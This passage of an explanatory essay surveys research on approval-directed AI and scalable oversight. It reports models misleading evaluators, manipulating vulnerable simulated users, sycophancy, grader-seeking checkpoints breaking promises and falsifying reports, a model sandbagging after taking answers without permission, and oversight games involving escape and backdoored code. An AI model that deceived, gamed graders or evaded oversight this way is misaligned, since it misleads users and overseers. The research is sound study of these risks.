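| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
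| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of.

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that paper's code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but training cut off the model's input after fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good.

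They reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model, full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the older model or how it was prompted. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human raters often lack information too.

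Fluri and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and its results remain good evidence that people in a hurry accept well-argued mistakes. Their rerun of the training weakens the claim that ordinary training produces such arguments. The original model learned to persuade when neither it nor its grader could tell which answer was right. Once both could read the story, correct answers brought more reward than persuasion did.

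### Ratings from users

Fluri and colleagues accept that a model trained on ratings has an incentive to mislead its raters. They distinguish paid annotators, the group Wen's experiment was meant to represent, from ordinary users, whose feedback has already caused problems in released products. A user rates an answer to their own problem and may want reassurance more than accuracy.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users rewarded harmful answers and could be identified from the conversation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbots learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. One told a recovering addict to take a small hit of methamphetamine to get through the week. An average over all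 users would hardly show the problem, and standard tests for sycophancy often missed it. Adding safety examples to training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

The users were language models playing scripted roles, so the experiment can't show how often real people would reward such answers. A few months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI's account of the episode, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

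The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, automated tests looked good and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later wrote that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The thumbs ratings probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI's account doesn't isolate their effect.

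Flattery can also change the person who gives the rating. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

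*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a similar pattern in real conversations with Claude. Users rated conversations favourably even when their beliefs, values or actions had drifted from reality. The paper warns of a feedback loop in which AI systems weaken people's judgement and developers then train new systems on those people's feedback.

### Following the grader or the developer

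Much recent training replaces human raters with an automated grader, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). A capable model may learn that graders exist and start choosing its behaviour by what it thinks they reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains that people often confuse this with reward hacking. A model can do either one without the other:

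| | Reward-seeking | Not reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward hacking** | Writes a program that only recognizes the tests, because it expects this to score well | The racing-game boat circles for points, with no concept of a reward |
| **No reward hacking** | Considers the same trick but expects a grader to catch it | Solves the task without thinking about its score |

Both models in the bottom row do what their developers wanted, so their behaviour can't reveal which of them is seeking reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tell such models apart by changing what they believe about the grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used choices with no right answer, such as whether a program should put text in single or double quotation marks:

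1. Generate thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles and memos, in which OpenAI's grader rewards double quotes but OpenAI's leadership wants single quotes.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use double quotes.

grader gap = rate of double quotes in the first copy − rate of double quotes in the second copy

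A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The documents have to put these preferences in conflict because, in early trials with only one preference, models told what one authority wanted often inferred that the others wanted it too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model may recognize a test. When they tried stating them there, GPT-5.5 inferred that the conflict was a test and wrote the code the way the user preferred.

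To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, it showed a slight lean towards the grader in the user-pleasing version, perhaps because the original model already had one. The method also worked on models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. On one coding choice, this training had raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

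### Broken promises

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, the six possible pairings of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law), and both directions.

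On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although they should have grown too if later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

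Another experiment replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without the tool. It broke its promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
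| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would show the opposite pattern, and a model that valued promises would rarely break them in either case. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and it made the promise and used the tool anyway. The results were similar in a second experiment, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to a regulator.

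The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model was honest.

The late checkpoint resembles Christiano's Arthur, but the ratings it tries to earn come from an automated grader instead of Hugh, and neither the user nor the developer chose that grader as a judge of what they want. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asks for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the late checkpoint answers 4.

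These results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and OpenAI doesn't release models without safety training. But Højmark and colleagues list signs that newer models also think about their graders. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompts nor the model mentioned grading.

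A model's awareness of a grader may be fairly harmless. A comment on the study's forum version, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of graders, this mainly reduced superficial habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

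### An attempt to repeat the result

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the LessWrong user vigji described an attempt to repeat the study with Olmo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published versions from before and after RLVR. The attempt did not reproduce the effect.

Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may have failed to detect it. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could mean either. They had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the results became reliable, and they found that models sometimes recalled the documents when asked about them directly but not while working on a task.

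Reinforcement learning seems to make Olmo more likely to mention that it is being tested. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, the model almost never makes such remarks at first. They become common when it learns from example answers, drop sharply when it learns from comparisons between answers, and increase again during RLVR. If vigji's result is right, a model can become more aware of tests without becoming more inclined to side with the grader.

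Meinke, who supervised the original study, wrote a few days later that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He cited an incident in which models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to get a high score, although their training had surely never rewarded such hacking directly. The Olmo result suggests that his generalization may not hold for every model trained with RLVR. It doesn't refute the o3 result, since the two models were trained differently.

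### Why reward-seeking might spread

One explanation borrows from evolutionary biology, where the Price equation describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, then

change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time, and the others succeed 60% of the time. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 and the average reward is 0.62, so the share of attempts in which the model thinks about the grader rises by 0.018 / 0.62 = 0.029, from 10% to 12.9%. Thinking about the grader spreads even if nobody rewards it directly, as long as it correlates with success.

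*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a small simulation in which a trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with the rewarded quality, and less common when the correlation was negative. The trait's share couldn't change if no available action displayed it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring such pressures during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

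Training on many kinds of task can favor thinking about the grader over tricks that work on only one kind. Suppose each kind of task has its own trick, and every round of training on that task multiplies the odds of the trick by 1.5. Thinking about the grader helps less, so each round multiplies the odds of doing it by only 1.1, but it helps on every task. After 50 rounds on one task, the odds of the trick have grown far more. If the 50 rounds are split equally among ten tasks, each trick gets only five rounds and its odds rise about 8-fold, while the odds of thinking about the grader rise about 117-fold.

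*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. This might explain a difference between o3 and Olmo if o3's training was more varied, but a direct test would require training the same model on narrow and varied sets of tasks and comparing the grader gaps. Developers often add variety to training to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks, and if the prediction is right, this could also make reward-seeking more common.

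### Giving the rater more time

Wen's experiment contains a small comparison between first-glance and considered approval. The correct answers to the story questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. More careful raters would therefore have rejected the persuasive wrong answers that evaluators accepted after three minutes. This supports using considered approval to judge answers, but Wen and colleagues didn't train a model on such ratings. A model trained that way might have found arguments that fooled careful readers too.

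More time to reflect may help less when the advice has already influenced the rater. A participant in Cheng's experiment who became surer that they were right could reflect for an hour and still approve of the flattering advice. They would probably need to hear from someone else, such as the other person in the conflict.

Better ratings wouldn't necessarily stop a model from seeking reward either. A reward-seeker that expected a careful grader would try to satisfy that grader, which is close to what Christiano wants from Arthur. But it might behave differently if it expected a hasty grader or none at all. Højmark and colleagues compared the grader with users, the leadership and the law, but not with a more thoughtful version of the grader. Their method could make that comparison by teaching one copy of a model that its grader skims each answer and another that its grader investigates for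 a week. But the method may not work for much longer. One of the researchers said on the forum that he expected that more capable models might see through the false documents.

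## Can the AI do better than its overseer can judge?

Christiano acknowledged that the less able of Arthur and Hugh limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. In Arbital's copy of the essay, he gives the example of chess, where Arthur should make moves that are actually good but will make the moves Hugh thinks are good. One of Christiano's biggest concerns was that an approval-directed agent might need an extremely powerful overseer to match a goal-directed one, though he was "cautiously optimistic" that it wouldn't.

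The best-known example comes from a Go match in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. In the second game, AlphaGo played Move 37, which was so unusual that expert commentators first took it for a mistake. The program's model of human play had estimated the chance that a person would choose it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and Move 37 became the most admired move of the match.

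An imitator of strong human players would therefore have played Move 37 about once in 10,000 such positions. An approval-directed program overseen by the commentators would never have played it, because they would have rated ordinary moves higher. MONA accepts a similar loss for its short-sighted training.

But the commentators were reacting at first glance, whereas Christiano's Hugh considers each action at length. Arthur is limited to the best action that Hugh could recognize after long thought and with help, and Christiano proposed several ways to raise that limit.

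### Checking an answer instead of finding it

People can often check an answer they could never have found. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long, so a person reading a line every ten seconds without a break would need more than five years to read it. But it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

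An overseer could rate "publish this proof" close to 1 without understanding how the proof works. They would only need to confirm that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, and to trust the program that checked the steps.

Checking takes more effort when a proof is in ordinary prose. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours each to solve ten research problems in mathematics, then brought thirty experts together for two days to grade the solutions. The best system solved nine of the ten. The experts found most of the writing weak, and a badly explained proof takes longer to check even if it is correct.

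### Judging research proposals

Many decisions have no such test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers reading each one. They first gave scores from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researcher preferred.

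The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick it 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and they couldn't distinguish the other models from chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out that same month.

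Suppose Dana has a judge pick the best of eight proposals by comparing them two at a time in a knockout. The best proposal has to win three comparisons. If the judge is right 77% of the time, the best proposal has a 46% chance of winning all three. If the judge is right 60% of the time, that chance falls to 22%, which isn't far above the 12.5% chance of picking it at random. Real choices would often be harder, since the test includes only pairs that a researcher considered clearly unequal.

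The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that people or models could form a considered opinion in that time.

Where tasks have clear outcomes, a model can learn to judge better. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a test built from points in long tasks where an agent could have gone in either of two directions and the recorded outcome shows which was better. A model trained to make such choices then advised another agent, whose success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%.

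Some safety research also has results that anyone can measure, such as how often a model resists attempts to make it break its rules. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can delegate such work even to AI systems they don't trust, because the score shows how well the system did. People still have to decide which scores are worth improving, and current measurements can't settle whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

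### Thinking for longer than the agent does

Since Arthur mostly works from predicted ratings, it can predict what Hugh would conclude after thinking for much longer than the decision takes. Christiano suggests using this for very small decisions. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions before each move and predicts what Hugh would conclude about each position after ten minutes of thought. Each move would then rest on about 19 years of imagined thought. Christiano expects such a system to be much smarter than Hugh and to make some decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, which he considers an advantage.

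A program built this way might find a move like Move 37. AlphaGo found it by evaluating a great many possible continuations, though its evaluations came from games won and lost rather than from anyone's approval. If Hugh is the evaluator and consistently undervalues a certain kind of position, the program will avoid good moves that lead there. Hugh also approves only the individual steps, so he won't notice if they add up to a bad decision that he can't understand.

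Giving a model more time to reason doesn't always make it a better judge. Baig and colleagues tested this with five models judging the research proposals. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60%, and it was the only model that improved at both comparing proposals and scoring them one at a time. Models also had biases that reasoning didn't remove. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

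### Giving the overseer assistants

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes how a model can help a person judge that model's own answers. He writes Amp(M) for a person who answers questions with access to a model M. "Amp" is short for amplification, because the person can do more with M than alone. In approval-based amplification, training goes as follows:

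1. M answers a question or proposes an action.
2. A person considers the answer, asking M for as much help as she needs, and rates it.
3. Training adjusts M to get higher ratings, counting only the rating of the answer itself.
4. The improved M becomes the person's new helper, and the process repeats.

Suppose Dana's assistant proposes buying a delivery van for $12,000. On her own, she would rate the idea 0.8. Instead, she first asks one copy of the assistant to check the running costs, another to list what could go wrong, and a third to find out what couriers charge. She learns that the van would stand idle four days a week and that a courier would be cheaper, so she rates the idea 0.3. Training on this rating makes such proposals less likely, and the next version of the assistant should also be better at finding their flaws.

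Christiano pointed out that this rule defines the whole series of overseers in advance. When Hugh consults Arthur about a rating, Arthur's advice is itself an action that Hugh would rate, again with Arthur's help. The real Hugh only has to give a sample of the ratings, and a model learns to predict the rest.

Imitative amplification changes the second and third steps. The person uses M to produce her own answer, and M learns to give the same one. The two methods have different strengths:

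| | Imitative amplification | Approval-based amplification |
|---|---|---|
| What M learns to give | The answer Amp(M) would give | The answer Amp(M) would rate highest |
| Where unlimited training would lead | A huge tree of people consulting one another | A tree in which people alternate with models that seek their approval |
| Ideas that the people would never have | Out of reach | Possible, if the people can recognize them |
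| How it could disappoint | Some problems may need a flash of insight that no tree of people would have | Models may offer convincing ideas that turn out to be bad |

Hubinger finds the tree of people easier to trust, because designers can choose the people and influence what they do. He thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee anything about the other tree, since models at every level might learn to game their ratings. People would notice the problem if the models' bad ideas failed as soon as someone tried them, but if the failures took years to appear, the method would look better than it was. The designer could instead have the person write her own answer first and rate M by how close its answer is to hers. That leads back to the tree of people, but it gives up ideas that the people would never have had themselves.

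Dana's helpers are copies of the model trained to get her approval, so they might not point out every flaw in its proposals. Hubinger warns that a model trained this way may hide facts from its overseer. He adds that it could become a better helper than an imitator, because people rate useful information highly.

The researchers who judged safety proposals had human help, through discussions with a colleague. Overall agreement went from 53% to 49% after these discussions, but agreement among judgements made with strong confidence rose from 59% to 68%. Some disagreements arose only because someone had misread a proposal. The groups were small, and the experiment didn't test whether an AI assistant would have helped as much as a colleague.

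### Knowing what the agent knows

An overseer can be smarter than an agent and still reward it for the wrong thing. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer B who wants an agent A to do as well as it can by a standard U. If A takes action y, B gives it the reward B(y). For A, seeking reward is the same as doing well by U if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A. Roughly, this means that A can't predict in which direction B will be wrong:

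A's expectation of B(y) = A's expectation of U(y), for every action y that A could take

Suppose Dana asks her assistant for an original cake design. She is a much better baker, but the assistant has seen far more pictures of cakes. It can offer a modest design of its own, which she would rate 0.6, or copy one from a little-known bakery abroad. She would rate the copy 0.9 if she thought it was original, but 0.1 if she knew where it came from. The assistant knows that she will overrate the copy by 0.8, so it copies the design.

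To prevent this, Dana has to know whatever the assistant knows that bears on how good the design is, though she doesn't need to understand every calculation inside it. She could ask the assistant, but it gains by concealing the answer. A second copy of the assistant might recognize the design, if her questions bring out what it knows. It is hard to guarantee that they will, because training can give a neural network knowledge that no one can reliably extract.

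An overseer who meets this condition can be slow and expensive. In his debate with Ngo about myopic training, Rohin Shah imagined an overseer, made up of a person and AI systems, that was more capable than the agent it trained. The agent would still be superhuman, and it would be worth having because it was faster than the overseer. It could surprise the overseer with new strategies, as long as the overseer could have come up with them.

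### Ideas the overseer doesn't understand

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski asked how an approval-directed system could compete with systems that plan ahead freely. The approval-directed system might fall behind on ideas whose names mean nothing to the overseer, like the one in Byrnes's nanotechnology example. An overseer outside the system could wait and judge the finished invention, but a learned stand-in for the overseer inside the system has to rate the idea before anyone has explored it. The stand-in knows only what the overseer knows.

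One reader replied that the system must have built the new concept out of simpler ones. It could earn its reward by explaining the concept until the simulated overseer understood it well enough to repeat the experiments. If no explanation worked, the concept might be nonsense, and the overseer would be right to reject it. This could work for a few important ideas, but a system that had to teach its overseer new physics at every step would be slower than one that just tried things out.

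The overseer can also approve of a test without understanding what it tests. Suppose Dana's assistant wants to spend $200 to find out whether an unfamiliar enzyme keeps bread fresh. She knows nothing about enzymes, but she knows what $200 is worth and can tell whether a loaf is stale, so she can approve the test and judge the result. If the assistant has 1,000 such ideas, though, testing them all would cost $200,000, and she has no way to tell which to test first. An agent that acted on its own estimates could start with the most promising ones.

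Wei Dai suggested in a comment to Byrnes that people may face the same constraint. The most gifted often go into mathematics, where others can check their work, and less often into philosophy or long-term strategy. Byrnes thought this was part of the explanation, but added that many love mathematics. If Dai is right, approval-directed systems would also lag most in subjects where good work is hard to recognize.

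Byrnes goes further and rejects amplification as a way to build very powerful AI, because he doesn't expect its algorithms to work very well. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that people can accept a result far beyond their own abilities. But it doesn't refute him, because they relied on a checker, and most decisions have no such checker.

### Weaker judges and stronger models

Christiano also proposed that each AI system could help oversee a more powerful successor. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a more radical version, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors. It argues that developers will become increasingly uncompetitive if they don't hand over more decisions to AI systems.

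Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how well such a chain would work. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini", usually a more capable model that tries to defeat the oversight. They described the players' skill with Elo ratings, as chess federations do:

Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400</sup>)

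A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in 11. Each model had separate ratings for its two roles in each game, and Engels and colleagues compared these with its general ability, as measured by people's votes on the website Chatbot Arena. From the results, they estimated the chance that a chain of overseers would succeed when the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

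| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | What happened with more capable models | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Convince a judge of its side in an argument with another model | Judges improved, but debaters didn't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid being identified while eliminating villagers, until they no longer outnumber it | Both sides improved, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful behaviour in a program | Both sides improved, the attackers faster | 10.0% |
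| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Guards improved, but escapers hardly did | 9.4% |

The chances were lower still for more powerful final systems.

Splitting the task into smaller steps helps only up to a point. Suppose the final system is 500 points above the first overseer. Suppose also that the game favours the Guard, giving it a 200-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and that one point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in either role. In a single step, the Guard is 500 − 200 = 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With two steps, each Guard is only 50 points behind and wins 43% of the time, but the chain succeeds only if both of them win:

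| Steps in the chain | Success with a 200-point advantage | Success with a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 36% |
| 2 | 18% | 49% |
| 3 | 16% | 50% |
| 4 | 14% | 47% |

In this example, doubling the Guard's built-in advantage helps far more than adding steps. A computer that checks proofs gives the overseer an enormous advantage of this kind, because it rejects a false proof no matter how ingenious the proof is.

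The calculation assumes that a system is fully trustworthy once its overseer has won, and that the chances at each step can be multiplied together. A hidden flaw that one overseer missed could make the next one less reliable. But the figures may be too pessimistic for an approval-directed agent. Every Houdini was trying to defeat its overseer, while an approval-directed agent has a reason to do that only where a mistaken rating would be higher than an accurate one.

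The games were also simple, and the models date from early 2025 or before. More capable attackers in Backdoor Code succeeded more often because more of their altered programs worked, not because they hid the changes better. The result for debate, the most encouraging of the four, depends on the debaters opposing each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.
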